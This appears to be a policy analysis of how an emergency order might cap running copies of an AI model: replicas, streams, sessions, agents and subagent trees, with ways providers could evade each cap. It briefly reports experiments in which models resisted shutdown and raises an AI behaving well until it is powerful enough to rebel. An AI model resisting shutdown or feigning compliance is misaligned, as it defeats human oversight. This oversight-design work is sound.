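Joining servers into one replica can slow them down. The chips in a replica exchange results at every layer, and according to SemiAnalysis, the links between racks of GB300 chips are 18 times slower than those within a rack. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the delay could outweigh the benefit of the extra memory.

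Mixture-of-experts models, however, can gain a great deal from spreading each replica over more chips. LMSYS compared two ways of running DeepSeek-V3 on servers with eight H100 chips each. One ran a separate replica on each pair of servers. The other used nine servers as a single unit for generating tokens, and produced 5.2 times as many tokens per server. A provider that replaced four of the paired replicas with one of these units would cut its replica count by three-quarters and generate nearly six times as many tokens, using one more server. LMSYS measured only token generation and assumed that other machines could supply enough processed prompts. The larger unit also used other improvements, but LMSYS attributes the gain largely to batches four times as big, which fit because each chip held fewer weights.

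If the order also made the provider switch off the chips that ran the closed replicas, the provider could change the number format instead. Five eight-chip servers using 8-bit numbers hold about 2,175 streams, so the provider could lose half its hardware and still serve more streams than before.

Smaller formats can make answers slightly worse. Kozyrev and Maiboroda stored recent and important text in 8-bit numbers and older text in 3-bit numbers, which made the cache of a 27-billion-parameter model 3.5 times smaller than with 16-bit numbers. On 503 questions about long documents, the model's score fell by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, which few users would notice. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) points out that storing weights in 4-bit numbers also leaves more room for caches or lets the model run on fewer chips. By 2026, according to vLLM's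 *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, the weights of DeepSeek-R1 fitted on two of Nvidia's B300 chips. A replica of R1 could thus have two chips, or 144 as in DeepSeek's own writing units.

Using bigger batches is the simplest method because it requires no change to the hardware or the model. It works if the remaining replicas have spare memory, but it slows each stream. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, each chip produced a total of about 5,900 tokens per second when each stream ran at about 25 tokens per second, and about 200 when each stream ran at about 260. A provider that ran all its replicas at the fast setting could close 29 out of every 30, switch the last one to the slow setting and produce about as many tokens as before, though its customers would wait about ten times as long. Joining servers and changing formats needn't slow anything down.

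Even without an order, providers try to serve more traffic with fewer replicas because it saves money. vLLM's developers advertise that their faster software helps by "reducing the number of replicas needed" for the same traffic. According to StorageReview, Nvidia got up to 2.7 times as many tokens from the same GB300 hardware after six months of software updates. A cap on replicas would therefore become looser even if the provider didn't try to evade it, and an inspector who found replicas handling more requests couldn't conclude that the provider was cheating.

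A stricter order could fix the number of chips in each replica, the number format and the largest permitted batch. But fixing the chips per replica effectively caps the number of chips, so the drafter might as well count the accelerators that hold any of the model's weights. Joining servers into one replica would then free only the memory that duplicate weights had occupied, though the provider could still get more output from each chip with smaller number formats and bigger batches.

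### Software licences priced by the core

Software companies have long counted hardware. Oracle, which sells one of the most widely used databases, charges for some versions by the processor. This was simple until manufacturers began to put several cores, each able to run programs independently, on one chip. In 2005 Oracle changed its rules twice within six months. It still treated every core as a processor, but sorted chips into four categories and multiplied the number of cores by a different factor for each.

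Oracle still uses these factors. Its current table counts each core of an ordinary Intel or AMD chip as half a processor, each core of some older server chips as three-quarters, and each core of IBM's recent POWER chips as a whole one. Oracle Licensing Experts' *Oracle Database Licensing / Compliance* gives the example of a server with two 96-core AMD chips. Its 192 cores count as 96 processors, so at a list price of $47,500 per processor, the licences cost $4.56 million.

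Virtual machines caused a harder dispute. A virtual machine is software that makes part of a server behave like a separate computer. Suppose a customer runs the database in a virtual machine that may use eight of a server's 64 cores. Counting only those eight cores gives four licences, and counting the whole server gives 32. Under its partitioning policy, Oracle (2014) lets customers count only part of a server if they divide it in certain approved ways. Oracle Licensing Experts notes that several of the most common virtual machine products, including VMware's and Microsoft's, are not approved. The consultancy Redress Compliance says that with VMware, Oracle counts every core on which the database could run. In approved clouds, Oracle instead counts virtual processors and ignores the table of factors.

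Oracle's licensing rule for virtual machines would close some of the gaps in a cap on replicas. Oracle counts the underlying hardware because the customer can change a virtual machine's settings at any time. What counts as a replica also depends partly on settings, since a provider can join, split or resize replicas in software. An order modelled on Oracle's rule would count every accelerator on which the provider could run the model, including idle ones and those assigned to other work.

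For a large provider, however, that could be every accelerator it owns. If Oracle overcharges a customer, the customer loses money and can dispute the bill later, but an overcount in an emergency could shut down services unrelated to the dangerous model. Oracle can also rely on contracts its customers have signed, while a government would need some way to check the number of chips from outside.

A table of factors would also be hard to keep up to date for AI chips, because their output depends so much on software. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, AMD's chips ran it poorly. SemiAnalysis reports that by the 26th day AMD's engineers had made them more than 100 times faster using only new software. Any factor based on the first day's performance would have been that far off within a month.

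## Counting requests and sessions in progress

A provider can get round a cap on replicas by packing more requests onto each one. A cap on streams, meaning requests in progress, prevents this because every extra request raises the count. The server has to track each request it is working on, so the number is already available. But a stream usually lasts seconds, while the session it belongs to may last for hours, most of them idle. A limit on open sessions can therefore be ten times as strict as the same limit on streams, or far stricter.

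### Little's law

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a short formula for how many things are in progress at once. John Little proved it in 1961, and it is known as Little's law:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number in progress, λ is the average number that arrive per second, and W is the average time in seconds that each one stays. If two customers a minute enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, the shop has 20 customers inside on average. This holds whether they arrive evenly or in bursts, as long as about as many leave as arrive over the whole period.

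Suppose people start 10 sessions per second with a chat service, and each session lasts 30 minutes from the first message to the last reply. The service then has 10 × 1,800 = 18,000 sessions in progress. In each session the user sends nine messages, and the model takes 20 seconds to write each reply. Requests therefore arrive at 90 per second, and 90 × 20 = 1,800 streams are in progress. There are ten times as many sessions as streams because the model is writing for only 180 of each session's 1,800 seconds.

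In practice, nobody knows whether a reply is the last in a session when the model writes it, so the provider has to choose how long a session must be inactive before it counts as closed. The same service has 24,000 open sessions if the wait is ten minutes and 882,000 if it is a day, with 1,800 streams in both cases. An order that caps sessions has to specify the waiting time, or the provider can choose whichever one suits it.

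Counting streams raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a request may wait in a queue, and the server must then process the prompt before the model starts generating output. In the SemiAnalysis test that kept 4,096 requests in the system, more than a thousand were at one of these earlier stages. The order should specify whether such requests count.

Little's law also shows that a cap on streams doesn't limit how many requests they handle over time. If each request takes half as long, the same number of streams can handle twice as many. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second in early 2025. In December 2026, a newer DeepSeek model produced about 138 per second per stream, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A cap of 1,000 streams would therefore have allowed about 21,000 tokens per second at the 2025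 speed and 138,000 at the 2026 speed. The models and chips were different, but a cap written in 2025 would have become more than six times looser without anyone trying to evade it.

Going by the SemiAnalysis measurements of slow and fast streams, a provider that deliberately evaded a cap on streams by running a tenth as many, each ten times as fast, would need about 30 times as many chips to keep its output the same. Imposing a cap on replicas as well would make both caps harder to evade, because a cap on replicas rewards large, slow batches, while a cap on streams rewards small, fast ones.

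### Limits that companies already sell

Several companies already sell access by the number of requests in progress. Featherless, which hosts models such as Llama and DeepSeek, gives each plan a fixed number of units. Featherless' *Concurrent Unit Limits* lists how many units a request reserves: one for a model with fewer than 16 billion weights, two for a model with 16 billion to just under 35 billion, and four for a model with 70 billion or more. A customer with four units can therefore run four requests to the smallest models at once, or one request to a model in the largest group. The units become free when the request ends or the customer cancels it, and Featherless returns an error for any request that would exceed the plan's limit.

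The data company Databricks limits "provisioned concurrency", the number of simultaneous requests for which a customer has reserved capacity. Databricks' *Model Serving limits and regions* lists default limits of 1,024 for each endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) and each model, and 4,096 for each customer workspace. These limits apply to customers' own models and agents, and Databricks will consider raising them. By Little's law, a system that handles 1,024 requests at once and takes ten seconds to answer each can serve about 102 requests per second. Databricks also limits queries to 300,000 per second, but 1,024 simultaneous requests could reach that rate only if the average query took about three milliseconds. A limit on the rate of requests can therefore be far too high to restrain a language model even when a limit on simultaneous requests is tight.

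Serving programs have a setting that limits how many requests a server works on at once. An example in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* starts a server with a limit of 16 texts, and one from SGLang sets the limit at 32 requests. A provider with 20 replicas could obey a cap of 1,000 streams by setting each replica's limit to 50. A single count across all the replicas, checked before requests are assigned, would work better because separate limits would leave places unused whenever one replica was full and another was half empty.

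Featherless and Databricks each set limits per customer, so the total they allow grows with each new customer. An emergency cap has to cover all customers together, so somebody must decide whose requests the provider will refuse first.

A drafter could also adapt Featherless's units. The company charges more for large models because they take up more hardware. A government could similarly weight streams by danger, so that a stream that can act uses four units and one that only writes text for a reader uses one.

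### An identifier for each history

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest existing definition of an instance. It proposes an ID for every instance, much as every aircraft has a tail number. A bank or website dealing with an AI system could then look up its record, and investigators could trace the system after an incident. The ID has one part for the system and another for the instance, so a government could in principle count how many instances are in use under one system's name, although the paper isn't about caps.

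Chan and colleagues define an instance as an initial user plus a history of interaction, where the user can be a person, a group or a program. One continuous chat is one instance. Regenerating a reply starts a second instance, because the two histories can then develop separately. Copying a history for another user also creates a new instance. If a program combines two instances, for example by having them debate and giving both users the result, the combination is a third instance, since the first two can still continue separately. Reopening a saved chat doesn't create a new instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively let the chat keep its old ID, because earlier events in it may help explain what the instance does next.

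Chan and colleagues draw the lines here because one instance doesn't affect another unless they exchange messages or change the same thing in the world, such as a shared bank account. A record of incidents in one history is therefore much more useful to someone dealing with that history than to someone dealing with a different one. They admit that the separation can be imperfect, since two instances on the same chip might interfere with each other through a programming error or a computational shortcut.

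Suppose a user asks a question, regenerates the answer twice and continues only from the third version. Counting open chats gives one instance, while the rules in *IDs for AI Systems* give three, even though the user may never return to two of them and the model wrote only one answer at a time. The paper's definition separates the histories but doesn't determine which are running. IDs don't require that distinction, because an ID may have to stay available after its instance has stopped. A cap would need an extra condition, such as counting an instance only if the model has produced tokens for it in the last ten seconds.

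Providers also can't detect every new instance. If a user's own program combines the outputs of two instances, the provider sees those two but not the combination. A user can paste an old history into a new chat, which breaks the link between the two chats. Providers could look for similarities among one user's inputs, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps justified only when the stakes are high. People who run a model on their own hardware have no provider to issue IDs. Someone could attach one ID to many instances, which would make the count too low, so the proposal includes digital signatures and ways to tie an ID to particular outputs.

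Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of IDs for AI systems, mainly where the systems make large payments or contact people. Banks and telephone companies could ask for an ID before providing service. A cap aimed at streams that can act would apply to many of the same instances.

### Threads and personas

Philosophers have reached similar definitions by asking what a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers answers that it is a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory, a series of steps in which each step receives the history of the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarizes the argument. Chalmers rules out the weights because they are only numbers and can't reply by themselves. He rules out a particular machine because it serves many conversations and may pass any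 of them to another machine. He also rejects the "virtual instance", one model running one conversation on whatever machines are available, because the provider can change the model midway and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Chalmers compares such an entity to an Amazon shopping cart to show that it can be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains that the shopper has one cart, even though machines in many places maintain it.

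Congdon objects that a provider could in principle switch models at every token, and expects that the reply would still make sense. Congdon proposes instead that a thread lasts no longer than a single token, which is generated from the preceding text using whichever weights are running at that point. A cap based on this proposal would count tokens, so it would limit throughput.

*Where is the Mind?* argues, against Chalmers, that a change of model brings a new mind, and that the virtual instance is therefore a better candidate for the mind than the thread. A new model can't use the old one's key-value cache and has to process the whole transcript again. Anything the old model had prepared but not yet written, such as a rhyme for the end of the next line, may be lost. Moving a conversation to another machine running the same model is different, because that machine can rebuild almost exactly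 the same cache.

The paper then adds two more candidates, based on personas. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can make a model more malicious or more sycophantic by pushing its activity along one of these directions. There is also some evidence that models settle into a few stable characters, of which the helpful assistant is the best established. Long conversations can draw a model into another character, which the paper calls Aura and which claims to be conscious.

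The paper reports a small experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B, in which the cache of the model's past replies in an Aura conversation was edited to be more like the assistant's, while the text stayed the same. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. This preliminary result from one model suggests that the character persists at least partly through the cache.

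On the first persona view, a mind is one persona within one conversation, so a new mind begins when the assistant turns into another persona, Aura. On the second view, a model's assistant is the same mind in every conversation where it appears.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are open on one model. In 20 of them, the user regenerated a reply and is continuing both versions. Another 50 began on a different model, and in 10 others the assistant has taken on a persona called Aura.

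| What counts as one | Open now | Total since the conversations began |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Virtual instance | 1,020 | 1,070 |
| One persona in one conversation | 1,020 | 1,080 |
| One persona across all of a model's conversations | 2 | 3 |

The first three definitions differ only in how they count past minds. A change of model or persona replaces one mind with another, so it doesn't increase the number that exist at the same time, which is what a cap limits. The fourth definition is useless for a cap because the provider could double its conversations and still have two minds. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) raises the question of how to treat computations that a group of chips interweaves for many replies. A drafter can also leave that question open, because the server keeps the texts separate whatever the answer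 is.

A stream should count against the cap on whichever model's weights are producing its tokens, even if the conversation started on another model. If a conversation counted as a copy of the model that started it, a provider could avoid the cap by starting conversations on another model and then moving them to the capped one.

### Linking requests into sessions

Unlike counting streams, counting sessions requires a provider to know which requests belong together. In a stateless interface, each request arrives with its whole history but may have no session label, so the provider can use the history to link requests. If a new request begins with the exact text of an earlier request and its reply, it is almost certainly the next step in the same session. Servers already look for shared openings, called prefixes, so that they can reuse the cache.

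DeepSeek's figures from 1 December 2026, which cover two hours of real traffic to its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips, show how much text repeats. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the average request had 98,440 tokens of input and that 97.2% of input came from the cache. The servers had therefore already processed about 95,700 of those tokens, and about 2,760 were new. At full load, one chip could read about 26,000 new tokens per second, or 930,000 counting cached tokens.

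These figures give a rough idea of how long the sessions were. Suppose every session starts empty and each request adds the same amount of new text. After n requests, the model has received n(n + 1)/2 portions of text, of which n were new, so new text makes up 2/(n + 1) of the total. A share of 2.8% means about 70 requests per session. If every session began with 20,000 tokens of standing instructions that were already in the cache, the estimate would fall to about 56. It would fall further if the servers also cached the model's replies, which make the history longer without counting as new input.

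The cache rate doesn't show whose text was repeated. A rate of 97% could come from many customers sending the same text or from a few coding agents resending their own histories hundreds of times. 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, describes the first case, comparing the service to a noodle shop where 97% of the customers order the same bowl. According to the column, the data come from one type of machine between four and six in the afternoon, and an 80% load figure was an assumption.

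A November headline on the page of 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) puts another DeepSeek product, DeepSeek Harness, at 1.54 million users and 92 trillion tokens a day. If its requests were as long as those in the December figures and each took ten seconds, Little's law gives an average of a little over 100,000 streams, or about one for every 14 daily users. The ten seconds is a guess, and the number of streams changes in proportion to it.

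Linking requests by their text can merge separate sessions or split a single one. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same coding agent, whose requests all open with the same long instructions. A rule that linked any two requests with a long shared opening would count all these customers' requests as one session. Requiring a match with the whole earlier request and its reply avoids this, but it splits some real sessions. When a coding agent shortens its history to save space, its next request no longer matches the last one. The same happens if a program puts the current time at the top of every request. And if five requests continue the same history, the text doesn't show whether a user regenerated a reply four times or an agent began five lines of work.

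An operator could also hide a session by changing a word near the start of the history before each request. This would be expensive because the server could no longer use its cache. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens for new input and 0.02 yuan for cached input, according to 大G看科技. For a request like the average one in December, losing the cache would make the input cost about 21 times as much. That would discourage a business from hiding its sessions, but not someone using a stolen account.

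Inspectors shouldn't rely on cache records, because these depend on how the provider has set up its servers. The SGLang example that limits a server to 32 requests also switches off the reuse of shared openings. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, from the software company Alauda, describes a setup in which the cache was on but never produced a match, so an inspector who looked only at cache matches would conclude that the server had no continuing sessions. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* explains that a different setup gets no matches unless one option is on. It would be safer for the provider to compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each block of text and compare the hashes. The inspector could then check the links without reading anyone's conversations.

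### Lowering the count without running less

A provider can close idle sessions without many users noticing, because a program can resend the saved history when the user next types something. If the government orders the chat service with 18,000 sessions to halve them, the service can close 9,000 idle ones and keep all 1,800 streams running. It could also close every session as soon as the model finishes a reply. Only 1,800 sessions would then be open, and the cap on sessions would in effect be a cap on streams. To prevent this, the order could count every history that received a request in the last hour, whether or not the provider has closed its session.

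Users can also lower the count by packing several tasks into one history. Someone with ten jobs could put them all in one conversation and ask for the next step of each in every reply, turning ten sessions into one and using one stream instead of ten. Under a cap on streams, this slows the work, because one stream has to write all ten steps in turn. At DeepSeek's recent speed, it would produce 138 tokens per second, while ten streams would produce 1,380. But packing doesn't reduce the number of targets, since a single reply can contain commands aimed at ten companies. A cap on sessions is even weaker, because one session can send ten requests at once from the same history and get all ten replies at full speed.

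Many interfaces also let a customer ask for several answers to one request. The server reads the prompt once and writes the answers in parallel. If the customer asks for 100 answers, a log of incoming requests shows one entry while the replica produces 100 separate texts. This is a good way to attack a difficult problem when only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt to find a flaw in a program has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, 100 of them have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. By the rule in *IDs for AI Systems* that a regenerated reply is a new instance, these would probably be 100 instances. A cap should count them in the same way:

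A stream is one sequence of tokens that a model's weights are currently extending. Each stream counts separately, even if several answer the same request or continue the same history. A stream counts against the model whose weights are producing its tokens.

The order should also specify whether the limit applies at every moment or to an average. Either way, a cap of 1,000 streams allows about 10,000 agents if each spends a tenth of its time generating text and the rest waiting.

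## Counting agents and the subagents they start

Unlike a cap on streams, a cap on agents would include agents that are waiting for a tool to finish. But agents can lie idle for months, and they can start other agents. A drafter has to decide whether an idle agent counts, and whether an agent with seventeen subagents counts as one or eighteen.

### Agents that sleep between tasks

Cloudflare's *Limits*, a page for developers who build agents on the company's network, allows each account to have tens of millions of "running" agents at once. The limit can be this high because a running agent may be idle. Each agent is a small program that can store up to 1 GB of data. It gets 30 seconds of processor time, renewed whenever a message or scheduled task arrives, and can wait indefinitely for a language model to answer. The figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how many agents customers have or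 how many are working.

Suppose a customer has 10 million such agents, each of which wakes once a day and works for a minute. By Little's law, about 6,900 of them are awake on average, or one in 1,440. A cap of one million existing agents would force the customer to delete nine-tenths of its agents, while a cap of 10,000 awake agents might never affect the customer.

The number of agents awake at once can be far above the average. If all 10 million agents have a task scheduled for midnight, they all wake together. A cap on awake agents therefore needs a check before each agent wakes, and the provider can do this by holding the agent's first request in a queue.

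An agent is awake if it has an unfinished task, whether its model is producing tokens, its tools are running or it is waiting for subagents. It is asleep if it has nothing to do until the next message or scheduled time. An operator could abuse this distinction by ending each task early and scheduling the rest for a minute later. An order could prevent that by counting every agent that was awake at any time in the last ten minutes.

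Agents can also change models. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) separates the parts of an agent that last from those an operator can replace. The lasting parts are its identity (such as its name, mission and values), its memory, and its "body", meaning its set of actions and procedures. The replaceable parts are the model, the program that runs the loop, and the machine. An agent can therefore outlive any particular conversation, model version or computer.

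This definition is useful for a bank that wants to know whether it is dealing with the same agent as last month. But a cap on one model should count agents like streams, each only against the model it is using now. *How to Count AIs* compares such gradual changes to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and finds no agreed point at which an old agent ends and a new one begins. A cap doesn't need such a point because it limits how many agents are active at the same time.

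The same reasoning applies to agents restored from saved files. If the original has stopped, the restored agent replaces it and the count stays the same, but if both are awake, they count as two. Claude Code already prevents one form of this duplication. It won't relaunch a dynamic workflow that a user has stopped until the old agents have exited. According to Anthropic, agents that had finished normally then return their saved results without running again, and those that were interrupted start over. If 80 of 100 agents had finished and none had failed, relaunching the workflow would wake at most 20.

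An inspector shouldn't count agents by asking them who they are, because the operator's records are a better basis for a count. Zhao and Zhao gave three OpenAI models 16 invented identities each, and every identity included a named predecessor. All 48 answers gave the predecessor's name when the researchers asked for it. When they asked more generally who the agents were and where they came from, the agents usually left this information out. Only one of the 48 answers named the predecessor, and only 14 gave the agent's own name.

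### What the provider sees

The operator's program tracks which agent started which, but the provider receives only requests, and "request" can mean different things. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of 665,453 model calls from Claude and Codex coding sessions, uses "request" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, and calls each model call an "agent step". One TraceLab request could therefore reach the provider's servers as hundreds of model calls.

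Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* studied customers' agents one tool call at a time because the company couldn't reconstruct how separate calls combined into longer tasks. With Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic could link requests across sessions and follow whole tasks. A cap on agents would be much easier to apply to Claude Code than to a customer's program, even if both used the same model.

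The text-matching methods that link one agent's successive requests don't connect a subagent to its parent, because the subagent starts with an empty history. The provider could instead look for the parent's instructions, which the parent usually writes itself and which then appear near the start of the subagent's history. But the operator's program can reword them before passing them on. In a dynamic workflow there may be nothing to match, because Claude writes one script and the script composes the instructions for each subagent.

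### One root and seventeen subagents

*How to Count AIs* opens with an imagined case set in 2030. When a user accepts Claude's offer to improve a slow internet connection, Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service based on GPT-7. Small, cheap Qwen agents examine nearby access points, and an Alexa device coordinates with them all. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the Claude that approved the connection.

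The number of Claude agents depends on the counting rule. Suppose an inspector had looked in while the work was under way and found this:

```
Root agent: waiting for its subagents
├── 7 testing the network: 3 generating, 4 waiting for a test
├── 6 consulting the service: 2 generating, 4 waiting for an answer
└── 4 checking the router's settings: all finished
```

| What the inspector counts | Result |
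|---|---|
| Root agents | 1 |
| Streams | 5 |
| Awake agents | 14 |
| All agents in the tree, including finished ones | 18 |

Counting roots shows how many tasks people have started and who started them. The count would be the same if Claude had started 1,700 copies. Counting awake agents is better if the danger is that agents will coordinate, since all 14 can still act on what the others find. The total of 18 matters if the danger is fast spawning, because a count of awake agents taken every few minutes would miss an agent that starts and finishes within seconds.

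None of the four results includes the Qwen agents, Alexa or the GPT-7 service, because a cap on Claude doesn't cover other models. In the story, those agents did some of the most important work.

### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two reasons for identifying an AI. Thin identity connects each AI action to a responsible person, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

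The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, because owners can't supervise everything their agents do. If the law could punish only Walmart for a murder committed by an employee, it would do little to deter the employee. The paper uses twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the choice of unit matters. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty. If the twins don't mind which of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. By this reasoning, the eighteen Claudes are one agent if they share a goal, and eighteen if each cares only about its own task.

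Finding out which is true would be very hard. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research in which several models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when they read that the machine held their only copy. That suggests some models treat other copies as partial replacements for themselves, but an inspector couldn't use it to determine where one agent ends and the next begins.

The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. One AI would hold the company's secret digital key and use it to issue limited permissions, called tokens (unrelated to the tokens that models read and write). In the network example, one copy of Claude could inspect settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the token and wouldn't need to know whether it had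 dealt with the same copy the day before. Investigators could trace any signed action to the A-corp and its owner, which provides thin identity.

Thick identity would emerge more gradually. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, so an AI in charge of an A-corp has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. If it shared control with the wrong AIs, the A-corp would lose its assets and eventually close. The A-corps that survived would tend to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and applying the law to them wouldn't require knowing how many AIs were inside.

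The paper answers three main objections:

- Fines and confiscation work on people partly through fear, which AIs may not feel. The paper replies that an AI only has to pursue goals and adjust its behaviour when the costs change.
- An AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop, and an A-corp would help it acquire resources. The reply is that courts could see and seize those resources, and that a lawful way to prosper makes rebellion less attractive. This depends on the courts acting before the AI has become too powerful for them, so it offers little help in an emergency that develops over hours.
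- A-corps might come to own much of the economy. The paper answers that the profits from automation would otherwise probably go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and restrict what they do.

A register of A-corps wouldn't show how many copies of a model are running, since an A-corp could contain one agent or a million. But it would give a government someone to hold to a quota. A token that limits its holder's spending to $100 could also limit the holder to four subagents.

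Operators might respond by registering more A-corps. The paper argues in a footnote that registration costs and internal inconvenience would discourage this, and notes that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T doesn't get an extra quota for each subsidiary, and the paper mentions elsewhere that people hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. A single quota for all of a human owner's A-corps would be safer.

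### Limits in current products

Seventeen subagents is already a small number. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the model could direct up to 100 subagents, according to the company's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. The limit has been 300 since K2.6 came out in April, according to the company's *Agent Swarm*, and the feature now runs on Kimi K3. In one example, the system created 300 subagents to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects.

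Other companies limit different things. *Ingest*, the blogger zby's summary of Anthropic's documentation, gives two limits for a dynamic workflow, one on agents running at once and one on the whole run. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the makers of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, gives limits for each agent in the tree.

| Product | Limit on subagents | Further levels of subagents |
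|---|---|---|
| Kimi Agent Swarm | 300 at once | No limit published |
| Claude Code dynamic workflow | 16 at once, 1,000 per run | No limit published |
| Codex | 6 open agent threads by default | Not allowed by default |
| OpenClaw | 5 active per agent by default | 5 levels below the root by default |

OpenClaw's limit permits by far the largest tree, although it looks like the strictest. If every agent starts five others, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each subagent has its own allowance and doesn't use up the root's. An operator can raise the number of children to 20, which would allow more than three million agents in principle, though by default only eight of any agent's children can execute at once. In practice, the operator would run out of computing capacity or money long before reaching that number.

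OpenAI warns that allowing more levels of subagents in Codex can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of spawning, which use more tokens and take longer. Codex's limit on open threads still applies to the deeper levels.

A limit on how many agents run at once can also allow a lot of work. A Claude Code workflow with 1,000 subagents, limited to 16 at a time, needs at least 63 rounds but still runs them all.

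The number of subagents an agent starts depends on its training as well as on limits. Moonshot AI trains only the root agent to coordinate, and rewards it partly for getting subagents to work in parallel. Without that reward, the root tended to give all the work to a single subagent. The company also rewards completed subtasks, to discourage the root from starting agents that have nothing useful to do. A government that capped subagents would therefore be restricting behavior the company had trained into the model.

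### Whether more agents do more work

Moonshot AI reports that its swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, accuracy rose from 15.9% with a single agent to 33.3% with a swarm. The swarm also used far more computation, judging by the significantly higher number of credits customers are charged for these tasks, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from having many agents.

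A speed-up of 4.5 times is small for 300 agents. Khailo (2026), in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, explains why this happens, using a formula that the computer scientist Neil Gunther developed for machines with many processors. If N workers share a task, their output relative to a single worker is

N ÷ (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

where σ is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and κ is the cost of keeping each pair of workers up to date with each other. If κ is zero, adding workers always helps, but the output can never exceed 1 ÷ σ. This special case is called Amdahl's law. If κ is greater than zero, output eventually falls as workers are added.

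Suppose Moonshot AI measured its speed-up on tasks that used all 300 subagents, and that coordination added no overhead. The formula then gives a σ of about 22%. With the same σ, 20 subagents would be 3.9 times as fast as one. If a government cut the swarm from 300 subagents to 20, a 93% reduction, the swarm would lose only about 14% of its speed.

If coordination takes a lot of effort, a cap could even help the team. With a σ of 5% and a κ of 2%, four agents do the work of 2.9, seven do the work of 3.3, and sixteen do the work of only 2.4. An order limiting the team of sixteen to seven would raise its output by about a third.

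Khailo, a programmer, reports producing about 14,000 lines of code a month by hand and more than 70,000 with about four agents, and projects from a formula that eight agents would reduce the total to 67,000. The first two figures come from different periods, during which the models also improved, and lines of code are a crude measure of work. *CAID*, a study of how coding agents divide up tasks, provides better evidence. It found that about four agents worked best for building software libraries, according to Vaughan (2026), who recommends trying two for jobs such as reproducing research and considers Codex's default of six too high for most tasks.

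These results are about agents that share one task. If 300 agents each attack a different company, they have little to coordinate, so σ and κ are both close to zero and together they do nearly 300 times as much as one agent. A cap on subagents is therefore most effective against many separate attacks and least effective against a team working on one problem. Small teams aren't always best even on a shared task. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, hundreds of agents coordinated and achieved more than a single agent probably could have.

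### Ways to charge for a subagent

The simplest way to limit a tree of agents is to restrict its depth (the number of levels below the root) and its width (the number of subagents each agent may start). Each agent can apply these limits using only its own level and its number of subagents, so no central count is necessary. But the number of agents can multiply at each level, as OpenClaw's defaults show, so a drafter who sets both limits should calculate the largest tree those limits permit.

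A second approach counts every agent in the tree toward the root agent's limit. Once the tree reaches that limit, no agent in it can start another. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex already has a shared limit for tokens. The operator might set it at 100,000 tokens across all subagents, and the program stops the work when they have used them up. A shared limit on agents would work in much the same way, except that agents would stop counting toward it when they finished.

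*Spawn Limit Policy*, from Waxell, a company that sells software for controlling agents, describes two such limits. The developer can cap each tree, and the operator can set a separate cap, 50 by default, on subagents running at once. Before an agent starts a batch, the software counts the new subagents together with those already running. If 23 are running under a cap of 25 and the agent asks for five more, the software refuses the whole batch.

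Waxell's documentation also shows what can go wrong with a central counter. If the software can't read the counter, it lets the agent start any number of subagents, because Waxell doesn't want a counter fault to stop its customers' work. An emergency cap should refuse new subagents in that case. Setting the limit to zero turns the limit off instead of blocking all subagents. A policy that seems to cover a whole company keeps a separate count for each combination of agent and workflow, so a company with ten workflows and a cap of 25 could have 250 subagents.

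The third approach splits a parent's quota among its children. Suppose a root agent has an allowance of 18 agents, including itself. It starts four subagents and gives each an allowance of four, which leaves one spare. Each subagent uses one place itself and can pass on the other three. The tree can't exceed 18 agents however they divide their shares, and no agent has to check a central counter. The limited permissions in an A-corp could specify these shares.

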